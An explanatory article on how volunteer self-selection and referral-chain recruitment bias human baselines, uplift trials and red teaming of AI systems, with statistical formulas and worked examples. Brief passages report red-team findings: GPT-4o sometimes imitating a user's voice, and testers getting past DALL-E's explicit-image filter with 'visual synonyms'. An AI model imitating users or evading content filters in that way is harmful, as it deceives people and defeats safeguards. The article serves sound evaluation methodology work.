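# How self-selection and word-of-mouth recruitment bias expert AI testing

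## Who tests AI systems and how they are found

Companies, government institutes and academic researchers test artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and much of this testing needs people. Some people do the same tasks as the system so that researchers can compare the scores. Others do tasks with the system's help while researchers measure how much it helps, and others try to make it misbehave. The organisers usually want specialists, such as virologists or programmers, but they seldom draw them at random from the profession. They advertise, write to mailing lists, hire through freelance sites and ask colleagues for names, and the people they reach then decide whether to take part. These participants can differ from the profession as a whole in skill, free time or attitude to AI. If such a difference affects performance on the test, the results will not accurately represent the profession.

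### Three jobs for people

A human baseline is people's score or completion time on a task, which researchers compare with an AI system's. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) set one for machine-learning research. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and divided eight open-ended problems among them. The recruits designed experiments, an AI coding agent ran them, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as those best attempts. Many tests have no human baseline. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 benchmark reports for models that handle images and text, and only 49 gave one.

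Uplift is the difference in performance between people with access to AI and similar people without it. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to work on tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 novices to use large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Four people in the LLM group and five in the internet-only group completed the core tasks, so the main measure showed no uplift, although the LLM group tended to get further through the intermediate steps.

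In red teaming, people probe a system for faults or harmful behaviour. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports, for example, that testers found that GPT-4o, a model that can speak, sometimes imitated the user's voice. Red teaming produces a collection of faults with notes on their severity, and the developer can turn some of them into automated tests.

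Laws and company policies both rely on this work. The European Union's AI Act requires evaluations of the most advanced models, and New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53 require developers to report safety evaluations publicly (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice requires providers to evaluate each serious risk, for example through benchmarks, red teaming and uplift studies, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Companies also choose safeguards based partly on such evidence. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 covers uplift trials and expert red teaming on biological weapons. Anthropic could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help, and released it under stricter safeguards.

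The groups behind such a decision can be small. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's trial on acquiring biological weapons, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan, and that Anthropic found them through two contractors, Sepal AI and Mercor. In 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for a novel chemical or biological weapon. In an outside review, MCNAIR highlighted how much that conclusion depended on tests run with people.

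### Why the samples are rarely random

The target population is the set of people a result should describe, such as all practising virologists. To sample it at random, researchers need a list of its members, called a sampling frame. A national medical register can serve as a frame for doctors. Virologists have no list as complete, only the membership rolls of learned societies, which leave out everyone who never joined.

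Researchers therefore tend to settle for a convenience sample of people chosen because they were easy to reach. Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 specialists about 16 uplift studies, which mainly used convenience sampling through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach. These routes by which participants hear of a study are called recruitment channels, and published reports often give few details about them. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and judged existing methods neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented for robust comparisons with AI. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, developers should state how many people set the baseline, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them.

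### One virologist, five stages

Ruth is an imaginary virologist who runs a regional hospital's diagnostic laboratory. A company wants to know how well practising virologists solve laboratory problems and whether its model helps them.

**Belonging to the target population.** Ruth belongs to the target population if the company defines it to include hospital staff as well as university researchers. A loose word like "experts" doesn't make clear whether she does. Researchers sometimes can't recruit the people they want to study. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees explained that nobody can recruit actual attackers, so misuse studies use students or professionals instead. One interviewee had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive.

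**Hearing of the study.** Hong and colleagues advertised around Boston, at universities and community events, on social media and on recruitment platforms. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) recruited through the mailing lists, classes and laboratory activities of a German technical institute, and its volunteers probably knew more about AI than most professionals do, as the paper acknowledges. Ruth is not on any such list. People like her, outside the universities and cities where researchers advertise, never hear of the study and so never decide whether to join. When participants pass the invitation on to acquaintances, it also misses people with few contacts in the right circle.

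**Volunteering.** Suppose a former colleague forwards the advertisement. People then self-select, deciding whether to take part for reasons that may be linked to the result. One obvious reason is time. Hong and colleagues needed people for 39 four-hour sessions, five days a week through the summer, and 81% of their participants were undergraduates. Ruth could not have left her laboratory for that long. Another reason is money. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, paid its human experts $200 for each finished task, with a limit of five hours. That is $40 an hour for someone who needs all five, which may tempt a postdoctoral researcher more than a laboratory director.

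People's attitudes also affect whether they volunteer, but are harder to observe. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) recruited researchers in AI safety and ethics from conference attendees and the team's own professional contacts. The team suspected that those who volunteered for interviews already favoured research with human participants, so the strongest sceptics were under-represented. None of these reasons for volunteering creates bias by itself. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) explain that bias appears when people's tendency to respond correlates with their responses, which statisticians express as a covariance. They give the example of a survey about free-time activities, where people with little free time are presumably the least likely to answer.

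**Screening.** Organisers then check who qualifies. Liu and colleagues required a doctorate in a field such as molecular biology, or equivalent industry experience, plus at least a year of molecular biology or cloning and two years of Python programming. Ruth has the doctorate but would not qualify because she has never written Python. The requirement made sense for tasks that involve code, but it means the scores come only from biologists who program. Hong and colleagues instead excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, as well as people who would not accept random assignment to work with or without AI.

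Screening people for subject knowledge can miss other kinds of experience. Scale AI reports that some of the "non-experts" in a biology uplift study had already worked on evaluating language models and writing prompts for them.

Attrition, the loss of participants or tasks after a study has begun, tends to remove busy people and those who find the work too hard. Liu and colleagues excluded two incomplete submissions. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, 25 of the 153 novices left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis kept all 153 and counted the 25 as not completing. In that analysis, 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group succeeded at growing cells, a gap that fell just short of conventional statistical significance. Among the 128 who stayed, the figures were 80% and 63%, and the gap was significant. Both success rates and the apparent benefit of AI were higher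 among the people who stayed.

Losses at each stage of recruitment multiply. If a fifth of virologists hear of the study, a tenth of those volunteer, half of the volunteers pass the screen and four fifths of those finish, then 8 in every 1,000 supply the data. A small sample makes an estimate imprecise, but the estimate is biased only if those eight differ from the other 992 in something that affects the result. Published counts seldom help to show whether they do, because they leave out the early stages of recruitment. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), an online experiment, has an unusually full record: 366 people entered, 37 did not consent, 5 left during the instructions, 14 failed a comprehension check and 310 began. Even this record omits people who never saw the invitation or saw it and did not follow it.

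### Random assignment is not random sampling

Uplift trials randomly assign access to AI among people who have already joined the study. This does not remove self-selection bias, though it can seem to, because the participants themselves were not randomly sampled.

Suppose there are 1,000 virologists. AI raises the scores of 200 enthusiasts by 30 points each and those of the other 800 by 5, so the average gain is 10 points. Fifty people volunteer for a test, 40 of them enthusiasts, and the organisers randomly assign 25 to work with AI and 25 without it. On average, the two groups will have the same mix of people, and comparing them will correctly show a gain of 25 points for these volunteers. Repeating the random assignment would still give about 25 points, not the profession's 10, because the same 50 people would be taking part.

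*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes between internal and external validity. Internal validity concerns whether AI access caused the difference among the people studied, which random assignment helps establish. External validity concerns whether the finding holds for other people, tasks and settings. To support external validity, researchers have to name the target population and show how closely their sample resembles it.

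### Two different errors

A selected sample can give the wrong level of human performance, which matters most for baselines, or the wrong difference in performance between people with and without AI, which matters for uplift. Either error can occur without the other, as these invented scores show.

| Group | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole profession | 45 | 55 | 10 |
| Volunteers who are better at the task | 60 | 70 | 10 |
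| Volunteers who are better at using AI | 45 | 70 | 25 |

The skilled volunteers would give the correct uplift but set the human baseline 15 points too high, so an AI system that scored 50 would appear worse than the profession even though it outperforms it. The keen AI users would give an accurate baseline but an uplift two and a half times too large. If the researchers reported uplift as a percentage of the baseline, the skilled volunteers would improve by 17% and the profession by 22%, so the volunteers' uplift would also be too low.

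The results of Hong and colleagues' trial lean towards the first pattern. In the internet group, novices with stronger nonverbal reasoning succeeded more often at growing cells, but the researchers found no sign that reasoning ability changed the effect of AI. If it didn't, a sample with too many good reasoners would inflate the success rate without AI but perhaps leave the uplift roughly right. However, a trial of 153 participants could easily miss such a difference, because by the rule of thumb in the *Principles and Guidelines*, testing whether an effect varies between people takes about four times as many participants as testing the effect itself.

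### When a selected sample is the right one

Whether a sample is suitable depends on the question. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, aims to place AI systems along the range of human ability, so it proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Even a representative sample requires choosing whom to represent. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that a sample of all ages and health conditions would include babies and people with cognitive decline, and AI might meet that "human level" more easily than the level of healthy, educated adults.

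Jaffe and Sherburn were asking whether a model can match a strong researcher, so the profession's average would have been the wrong comparison. Eckman and colleagues likewise rank expertise above representativeness for specialised work. But "the best people can do" is also a claim about a population. With 24 experts on eight problems, the best score on each problem came from an average of three attempts, and recruiting more experts could only have raised that score or left it unchanged. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore describe their results as relative to the skill of the people they recruited. Burnell and colleagues are wary of using the top score in a sample because its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

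Red teams can be useful without being representative. Testers of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, discovered that "visual synonyms" got past its defences against sexually explicit pictures, and OpenAI strengthened the defences before release. It didn't need to know how typical the testers were to fix the fault. Their backgrounds would have mattered more if they had found nothing, since people with similar training may all overlook the same fault.

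## How volunteering shifts an average or an effect

Every member of a target population has some chance of joining a study's sample, which statisticians call the participation probability, or p. For Ruth, who sees no advertisements and can't leave her laboratory, p is close to zero. For a postdoctoral researcher in Boston with a free summer, it might be one in ten. Nobody knows these probabilities, but assuming they exist is enough to work out why the average among volunteers differs from the population average, and in which direction.

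### The bias of a volunteer average

Let Y be the score a person would get on the test. Multiply each person's score by that person's p and add up the results over the whole profession, and you have the total score that the organisers can expect from their volunteers. Adding up the p's alone gives the number of volunteers they can expect. Dividing the total by the number gives, very nearly, the average they will see:

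expected volunteer average ≈ mean(p × Y) / mean(p)

The bias is this figure minus the true average, mean(Y). Over a common denominator, that is

bias ≈ [mean(p × Y) − mean(p) × mean(Y)] / mean(p) = Cov(p, Y) / mean(p)

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of p and Y. It is positive when the people most likely to take part tend to score high, and negative when they tend to score low. *Can We Make Official Statistics with Self-Selection Web Surveys?* (Bethlehem, 2009) applies the formula to online surveys that anyone may answer, but the formula is not specific to surveys.

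In a hypothetical group of 1,000 specialists, half belong to a professional network through which the organisers advertise. Members are better at the task than non-members, and AI helps them less.

| | In the network | Outside it | All 1,000 | The volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 110 |
| Chance of volunteering | 20% | 2% | 11% | – |
| Score without AI | 60 | 40 | 50 | 58.2 |
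| Gain from AI | 5 | 15 | 10 | 5.9 |

A hundred volunteers come from the network and ten from outside it. The mean of p × Y is 6.4, and mean(p) × mean(Y) is 0.11 × 50 = 5.5, so the covariance is 0.9. Dividing the covariance by mean(p) gives a bias of 8.2 points, which is the difference between the volunteers' mean of 58.2 and the full group's mean of 50.

Only the ratio between the two participation rates affects the average here. If 10% of the network and 1% of the outsiders volunteered, the 55 volunteers would still average 58.2, as would the 220 volunteers at rates of 40% and 4%. A recruitment drive that doubles everyone's chance of joining therefore removes none of the bias. A drive that reaches only the outsiders and raises their rate from 2% to 8% lowers the average to 54.3.

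The bias is zero if everyone is equally likely to take part or if everyone would score the same. It is also zero if the people more likely to take part are, on average, no better or worse at the task than the rest. Anyone using a convenience sample has to hope this last condition holds, and whether it does depends on the task. Biologists recruited from a programming forum may be average at growing cells but far above average at writing code, so the same sample could be fine for a test of cell culture and useless for a test of coding.

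Bias can be larger when participation is low, though low participation doesn't create bias by itself. Bethlehem shows that the bias can't exceed the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread around the average) times √(1/mean(p) − 1). When 70% of people take part, the limit is 0.65 standard deviations. When 8 in every 1,000 do, as in the chain of losses among Ruth's fellow virologists, it is about 11 standard deviations, which rules out almost nothing. The same limit applies when researchers draw a random sample and some people in it don't respond, so a good sampling frame helps only if most of the people drawn from it agree to take part.

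### From scores to gains

For uplift, replace Y with G, the number of points a given person gains from having AI:

bias in uplift ≈ Cov(p, G) / mean(p)

Random assignment lets a trial correctly estimate its volunteers' average gain, and this formula gives the difference between that average and the profession's. *A Simple Approximation for Evaluating External Validity Bias* (Andrews and Oster, 2017) gives an equivalent result for randomised trials in general. It expresses the bias in terms of the covariance, among the participants, between individual effects and the weights that would make the trial sample match the target population. Types of people who rarely join get large weights, so the trial understates the average effect if they also gain the most.

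For the 1,000 specialists, the mean of p × G is 0.65 and mean(p) × mean(G) is 1.1, so the covariance is −0.45 and the bias is −4.1 points. The volunteers gain 5.9 points on average, whereas the whole profession would gain 10, so even a flawlessly run trial would underestimate the benefit by about two fifths.

This can happen even if none of the volunteers has thought about AI. Members of the network joined because they saw the advertisement, and they happened to need less help. The bias in uplift is also harder to detect than the bias in a baseline. Researchers can observe a person's score but not their gain on a given task, because each person does the task either with AI or without it. So even with a full list of who joined and who didn't, researchers could not calculate Cov(p, G) directly.

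### What 110 volunteers are worth

The covariance formula describes what to expect before anyone has signed up. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact version for the sample that actually turned up. Let R be 1 for each person who took part and 0 for everyone else, and let f be the share of the population in the sample. Then

error = correlation(R, Y) × √((1 − f)/f) × standard deviation of Y

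The identity follows from replacing p with R in the earlier formula, which makes the error exactly Cov(R, Y)/f. The covariance is the correlation between R and Y times their standard deviations. Because R is 1 for a share f of people and 0 for the rest, its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)), and dividing this by f leaves √((1 − f)/f). The identity holds whatever people's reasons for joining, provided that the recorded scores are accurate.

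For the 110 volunteers, the correlation is 0.288, which is modest by everyday standards. Multiplying it by the square root, 2.84, and the standard deviation, 10, gives 8.2.

Meng then asks how large a simple random sample would have to be to do equally well. This effective sample size is approximately f/(1 − f) divided by the squared correlation, a short form that *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) also gives. Here it comes to 0.124/0.083, or about 1.5. The 110 volunteers are worth one or two specialists picked at random. That sounds absurd, but it is easy to check. A single random specialist scores 60 or 40 and so misses the true average by 10 points. The average of two misses by about 7 points, taking the root mean square, and the 110 volunteers miss by 8.2. (The example is a little harsh because everyone in each half scores the same. If scores within each half also varied, with a standard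 deviation of 10, the volunteers would be worth about three random draws.)

A researcher who treated the volunteers as a random sample would report an average of 58.2 with a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 points, and the true value would lie far outside that range. Recruiting at the same rates from a profession twice the size would shrink the margin to 0.8 points, but the average would be just as wrong. Meng describes this as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In a large population, a far weaker correlation between responding and the answer is enough to cause this problem. Meng calculates that with a correlation of 0.005, about the size found for Donald Trump's supporters in a 2016 survey, 2.3 million answers would be about as accurate as 400 random ones. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) finds that bias reduced the effective sample size by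 more than 99% in the biggest states in 2024.

The identity is harder to apply to AI testing than to polling. Everyone in a sample has R = 1, so the sample contains no direct information about how R correlates with anything. Pollsters can work out the correlation after an election, when they learn the true vote. The organisers of a human baseline can't do this, because nobody ever gives every virologist the same test, so they must use evidence from outside the sample.

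Researchers also cannot assume that a correlation from one study applies to the next without checking the participation rates. If the rates in the example fall from 20% and 2% to 10% and 1%, the correlation falls from 0.29 to 0.20, but the error is still 8.2 points.

The identity also covers only averages and quantities researchers can write as averages, such as the share of people who pass. Meng notes that defining a similar measure for a population's maximum is an open problem. Jaffe and Sherburn's baseline is a sample maximum, the best human attempt at each research problem, so the effective-sample-size calculation has no direct counterpart for it.

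### Joining for the benefit

In the 1,000-specialist example, people's gains were unrelated to their reasons for joining, but in real studies the two will often be related. Someone who finds chatbots useful may be eager to join a study that supplies one, and someone who has tried them and given up may not sign up. Economists call this selection on gains, because people act on what they privately know or believe about how much they will benefit. They contrast it with selection on levels, where joiners may be better or worse at the task but their gains are no different from anyone else's.

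The standard account of such choices goes back to A. D. Roy's 1951 article about workers choosing between hunting and fishing. *Comparative Advantage, Self-Selection, and the Roy Model* (Autor, 2026) sets out the modern version. Each worker has two skills and takes the job that pays more. The choice depends on comparative advantage, which is how good a worker is at one job relative to the other. The best fisher in the village will hunt if hunting pays that person even more, so the people who choose an occupation are not necessarily the best at it.

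For AI, the two "occupations" are working with it and working without it. Call a person's scores Y1 and Y0. In the generalised form that Heckman, Urzua and Vytlacil (2023), in *Roy Models of Policy*, present, the person opts in if

Y1 − Y0 − C ≥ 0

where C is the cost of doing so. For a trial, C would include travel, lost working time and boredom, minus whatever the organisers pay. The fit isn't perfect. A volunteer in a randomised trial may have only an even chance of getting AI, and someone who already uses it at work gains no access by enrolling. Such people may even stay away because they would lose it on some tasks, a possibility that METR, an AI evaluation organisation, raised about its own trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025).

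If C is the same for everyone, people with larger gains are more likely to join, so Cov(p, G) is positive and the trial overstates uplift. This happened when most of the virologists who volunteered were AI enthusiasts.

When people volunteer for the benefit of using AI, this also shifts the baseline, and Autor's version of the model shows in which direction. If scores follow a bell curve, those who opt for AI are below average without it whenever the correlation between scores without AI (Y0) and with it (Y1) is smaller than the standard deviation of Y0 divided by that of Y1. If AI narrows the spread of scores, that ratio is above 1, so the correlation must be smaller, and the people with most to gain must on average do worse than others without AI. A study full of them would set the human baseline too low and the uplift too high, and both errors make the AI look better. If AI widens the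 spread, and people who are good without it are reliably good with it, the keenest joiners will be above average without it.

Self-selection inflates the average gain more when people can predict their own gains well. Suppose that gains average 10 points with a standard deviation of 5, and that people join if they expect to gain more than 10. With perfect foresight, the joiners would gain 14 on average. If their prediction errors had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average would be 12.8, and with a standard deviation of 20, it would be 11. Prediction errors also complicate comparisons between samples. *Decision Noise in Threshold Selection* (2026) shows that two groups with identical gains can produce joiners with different average gains merely because one group decides more erratically or sets a different bar for joining. A larger uplift among volunteers from a job board than among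 those from a mailing list would therefore not prove that AI helps job-board users more.

People's guesses about AI seem to be poor. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), some American adults predicted how much time and effort tasks would take with and without AI, and about 1,000 others did the tasks. People overestimated AI's benefit on simple tasks.

### Do the people with most to gain come forward?

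*Normal Gen Roy Model* (Heckman, 2023) shows that the pattern reverses when costs rise steeply enough with gains, so that joiners gain less than other people. Under the rule above, this happens if each extra point of gain comes with more than one extra point of cost on average. Ruth may be such a case. She works alone in a regional hospital with nobody to consult, so a model that answered her questions might help her more than it would help a university researcher with colleagues, but working alone also means she can't leave the hospital.

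The evidence from outside AI is mixed. *Does Working from Home Work?*, by Bloom, Liang and colleagues, found that volunteers can sort themselves well after some practice. A Chinese travel agency randomly assigned employees who had volunteered for the experiment to work at home or in the office. When it later let them choose again, over half switched, and the gains from home working almost doubled, to 22%. Learning and better sorting both contributed. But many of these volunteers had misjudged which arrangement suited them.

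In *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing*, DiTraglia, McIntosh and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to measure self-selection. They randomly divided about 4,500 pawnshop customers in Mexico City into three groups. One had to repay in monthly instalments, one kept the usual flexible loan, and one could choose. Only 11% of the last group chose instalments. The choice group's costs should differ from the flexible group's only because of these people, so comparing the two groups isolates the effect on choosers. Comparing the choice group with the compulsory group isolates the effect on people who would decline instalments. Instalments saved these people 192 pesos on average, slightly more than they saved customers as a whole, and the researchers found no evidence that people's choices depended on how much they stood to gain.

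In other cases, the people who opt in benefit less than those who stay out would have. Among American households with access to a 401(k) retirement plan, those that took part gained about $26,000 on average, while those that stayed out would have gained about $40,000 from taking part, according to *Estimation of heterogeneous individual treatment effects with endogenous treatments* (2016). *Mind the Gap* (2023) reports a weak tendency of the same kind in sign-ups for reminders to renew benefits, where better-off households enrolled somewhat more often even though the benefits helped them less.

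These people were choosing a loan, a pension or a reminder for themselves, which is a bigger decision than whether to spend an afternoon on a study, so I would not apply the numbers to AI trials. But the cases make it hard to assume that volunteers for such a trial are the people AI helps most.

### Skill, ceilings and thresholds

Skill is the most likely link between volunteering and benefiting from AI, because it can affect both. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) gave 1,174 Argentine adults a business problem to solve, some with an AI assistant and some without. AI raised the scores of less educated people by 1.24 standard deviations and those of more educated people by 0.83, narrowing the more educated group's lead from 0.55 to 0.14.

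These figures give a more realistic sense of the bias's size than the invented specialists do. In a population split evenly between the two groups, the true average gain would be 1.04 standard deviations. If the trial drew ten better-educated volunteers for every less-educated one, the same ratio as among the 110 specialists, it would measure a gain of 0.87. That is about a sixth too low, compared with two fifths in the invented case.

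One reason skilled people can gain less from AI is a score ceiling. Someone who already gets 90 out of 100 can't gain more than 10 points, however much the AI would help with harder questions. With a ceiling, a study of skilled volunteers therefore understates uplift even when AI is equally useful to everyone. On a test so easy that nearly everybody gets close to full marks, the bias in baseline scores almost disappears, but only because the test doesn't separate good specialists from ordinary ones. Cruces and colleagues checked for a ceiling and found that scores with AI were still widely spread, so a ceiling doesn't explain their result.

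A skill threshold has the opposite effect, so results from skilled volunteers overstate uplift. Some tasks require enough knowledge to ask the right question or notice a wrong answer, and people below that level get little from AI. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports an experiment with 318 university students in which those with stronger prior knowledge were more likely to question the assistant actively and critically, and tended to benefit more. Cruces and colleagues cite a trial among Kenyan entrepreneurs in which AI advice helped the stronger businesses and harmed the weaker ones. If the network's members gained 15 points and the outsiders 5, the same 110 volunteers would gain 14.1 on average, while the average across the profession would still be 10.

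When a task has both a threshold and a ceiling, beginners can't use the help and experts don't need it, so people in the middle gain the most. A trial of graduate students might then overstate the uplift for both novices and professors.

### Do expert volunteers always make AI look worse?

Volunteers give the AI a high baseline to beat and gain little from using it if they are more skilled than their profession and skilled people gain less. Both assumptions hold for the 1,000 specialists, but either can fail. Keeping the example's participation rates and gains, or swapping either or both, gives four results for a profession with a true baseline of 50 and a true uplift of 10.

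| Who volunteers more | Who gains more from AI | Measured baseline | Measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled people | Less skilled people | 58.2 | 5.9 |
| Skilled people | Skilled people | 58.2 | 14.1 |
| Less skilled people | Less skilled people | 41.8 | 14.1 |
| Less skilled people | Skilled people | 41.8 | 5.9 |

AI looks worse on both measures only in the top row. It looks better on both when less skilled people volunteer more and gain more.

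The assumption about gains has decent support for routine professional work. Cruces and colleagues review trials with consultants, customer-support agents and software developers in which weaker or less experienced workers gained most. At the Boston Consulting Group, for instance, the lower-performing half of consultants improved by about 43% and the upper half by 17%. The Kenyan and student results are exceptions, as is a study of more than 160,000 software developers in which the gains were concentrated among experienced developers.

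The assumption about who volunteers is shakier. A fee of $40 an hour attracts junior people more than senior ones, and senior people are often more skilled. The evidence on whether AI enthusiasts are more skilled is mixed. Humlum and Vestergaard (2024), in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, linked a survey of Danish workers to official earnings records. ChatGPT's users had earned more than other workers even before it arrived, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Who uses ChatGPT?* (2024), which suggests that a sample of AI enthusiasts might be abler than average. But in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), a bargaining experiment in which participants could let an AI negotiate for them, the better bargainers apparently preferred to play for themselves.

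A model that looks less useful can also look safer. In a trial of whether a model helps novices work towards a biological weapon, a small uplift is reassuring. Able volunteers who needed little help would reduce the measured uplift, and a developer could take that as evidence that the model needs fewer safeguards.

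## What happens when participants recruit their acquaintances

The formulas for volunteer bias assume each specialist has a separate chance of joining a study. Once participants pass the invitation on, a person's chance also depends on who joined earlier. A referral chain is a sequence of participants, each recruited by an earlier one, and researchers call a sample built this way a snowball sample. In *Methods for Inference from Respondent-Driven Sampling Data*, Gile, Beaudry and colleagues (2018) describe how researchers usually start with people they can easily reach, then invite all the relevant contacts of each person. Snowball sampling is a last resort for populations without a sampling frame. Paskov and colleagues used it in their study of uplift trials.

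The main difficulty is homophily, the tendency of people to know others like themselves. Virologists mostly know people who work at the same kind of institution, such as a university or a hospital. If the first few participants work at universities, most of the people they invite will too.

### A chain between two groups

Suppose a profession is split evenly between university researchers (group A) and hospital staff (group B). Each participant invites one other person, and 90% of invitations go to someone in the same group. Goel and Salganik (2009) analyse this model in *Respondent-driven sampling as Markov chain Monte Carlo*.

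The organisers start with a colleague from group A. The first recruit is from A with probability 90%. The second is from A if both invitations stayed within the group (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or if both crossed over (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which makes 82%. For the third, the calculation is 0.82 × 0.9 + 0.18 × 0.1, or about 76%. In general, after t invitations,

chance of being in A = ½ + ½ × 0.8^t

where 0.8 is the chance of staying in the group minus the chance of leaving it.

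| Recruit | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 5th | 10th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being from group A | 90% | 82% | 76% | 66% | 55% | 51% |

By the twentieth recruit, the first colleague's group has little effect on which group the new recruit comes from, but the average still includes everyone who joined earlier. In a chain of ten people, counting the first colleague, 72% come from A on average. If A's members average 60 points on a test and B's average 40, the chain's expected average is 54.5, while the profession's true average is 50. With 90 people in the chain, the expected error falls to 0.6 points.

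Goel and Salganik prove that a population made of many small circles gives the same results as one made of two large groups, provided that half of the circles resemble A, half resemble B, and invitations cross between the two types equally often. A profession scattered over hundreds of laboratories can therefore have the same problem, and organisers would find it harder to notice.

Real chains probably mix more slowly than this. The model assumes that only the recruiter's own group affects who comes next. Gile and colleagues report that this assumption fails in studies of people who inject drugs, where HIV-positive participants were more likely to recruit someone HIV-negative if an HIV-negative person had recruited them. Similarly, a hospital virologist invited by a university friend probably has more university friends than Ruth does, so a chain that crosses into hospitals may soon cross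 back to universities.

### What 90 recruits are worth

A long recruitment chain still gives less precise results than a random sample, because people close together in the chain resemble each other. The design effect measures this loss of precision by dividing the variance of an estimate by the variance expected from a simple random sample of the same size.

If everyone in A scores 60 and everyone in B scores 40, the scores of two people k invitations apart have a correlation of 0.8^k. For each person, these correlations add up to 4 in each direction (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 and so on), or 8 in total, and adding 1 for the person's own score gives a design effect of about 9. The 90 recruits give an estimate of the average about as precise as one from 10 people picked at random, with a standard error of about 3 points instead of the 1 point expected from a random sample of 90. This comparison leaves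 out bias, which Meng's effective sample size includes.

A design effect of 9 is the worst case for this amount of homophily, because in this example a participant's group completely determines their score. If scores within each group had a standard deviation of 10 points, the design effect would be 5. In Goel and Salganik's milder example, a disease affects 30% of one group and 10% of the other. The design effect is 1.5, so 500 recruits give as precise an estimate as 335 people chosen at random.

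### Why branching chains do worse

Some participants invite nobody, so a chain in which each person invites only one other soon ends. Researchers therefore let each person invite several others. The sample grows faster, but its members are fewer referrals away from the first participant and from each other.

Suppose each participant in the two-group example recruits two people, and the study stops after five rounds. That gives 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 people.

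| | Single chain of 63 | Branching sample of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| Invitations between the first person and the last | 62 | 5 |
| Expected share from A, starting in A | 54% | 71% |
| Expected average score (true value 50) | 50.8 | 54.2 |
| Worth in random picks, starting from a random person | 7.5 | 3.5 |

A sixth round would double the sample to 127 people but raise its effective size only to about 5. *Network driven sampling; a critical threshold for design effects* (Rohe, 2015) explains that as a branching sample grows, the typical distance between two members increases only slowly, so they stay correlated. If the average number of recruits per person exceeds a threshold, the design effect keeps growing with the sample. With the example's homophily, that threshold is 1/0.8², or about 1.56.

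Goel and Salganik also tried a realistic recruitment pattern, taken from a study of people who inject drugs in two Mexican border cities. About a third of participants there recruited nobody, a third recruited three people, and the rest recruited one or two. With this branching, the 500 recruits in the disease example gave as much information as 136 randomly chosen people, down from 335 in a single chain.

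More starting contacts help if they come from different parts of the profession. If five starters all come from A, the first round is still 90% A and the second 82%. In the example, a company that asks its own scientific contacts for names and stops after a round or two would expect an average score of 56 to 58. If AI adds 5 points to the scores of A's members and 15 to those of B's, the company would measure an uplift of 6 to 7 points instead of the true 10.

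### Respondent-driven sampling

Heckathorn (1997), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, proposed a more disciplined way to use referrals to study "hidden" populations, which have no sampling frame and whose members could be in danger if others knew they belonged. Researchers have since used the method in hundreds of studies, mostly of groups at high risk of HIV.

Researchers begin with a handful of varied participants, called seeds, and give each one a few coupons, usually three, to pass to contacts in the target population. Contacts who bring a coupon to the study take part and receive their own coupons to pass on. Participants earn one payment for taking part and another for each person they recruit. Serial numbers on the coupons show who recruited whom. Because each participant can invite only a few people, the sample has to spread further from the seeds than a snowball sample of the same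 size.

Researchers also ask how many members of the target population each participant knows. Call this number d. Heckathorn's original version didn't use it for weighting, and relied on assumptions that, according to Gile and colleagues, were never widely believed. Salganik and Heckathorn introduced weights in *Sampling and Estimation in Hidden Populations Using Respondent-Driven Sampling* (2004), and Volz and Heckathorn derived a simpler formula in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling* (2008):

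estimated average = sum of (Y/d) / sum of (1/d)

Y is a participant's score, and both sums run over the sample. Someone with 20 contacts can receive a coupon from four times as many people as someone with 5. In a long chain of random invitations, a person's chance of being the next recruit is proportional to their number of contacts, d, so dividing by d cancels the advantage of having more contacts.

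For example, suppose half the people in a profession have 20 contacts each and score 60, while the other half have 5 contacts each and score 40. The chain reaches well-connected people four times as often, so 100 recruits would include about 80 of them, and the plain average would be 56. The formula gives (80 × 60/20 + 20 × 40/5) / (80/20 + 20/5) = 400/8 = 50, which is the profession's true average.

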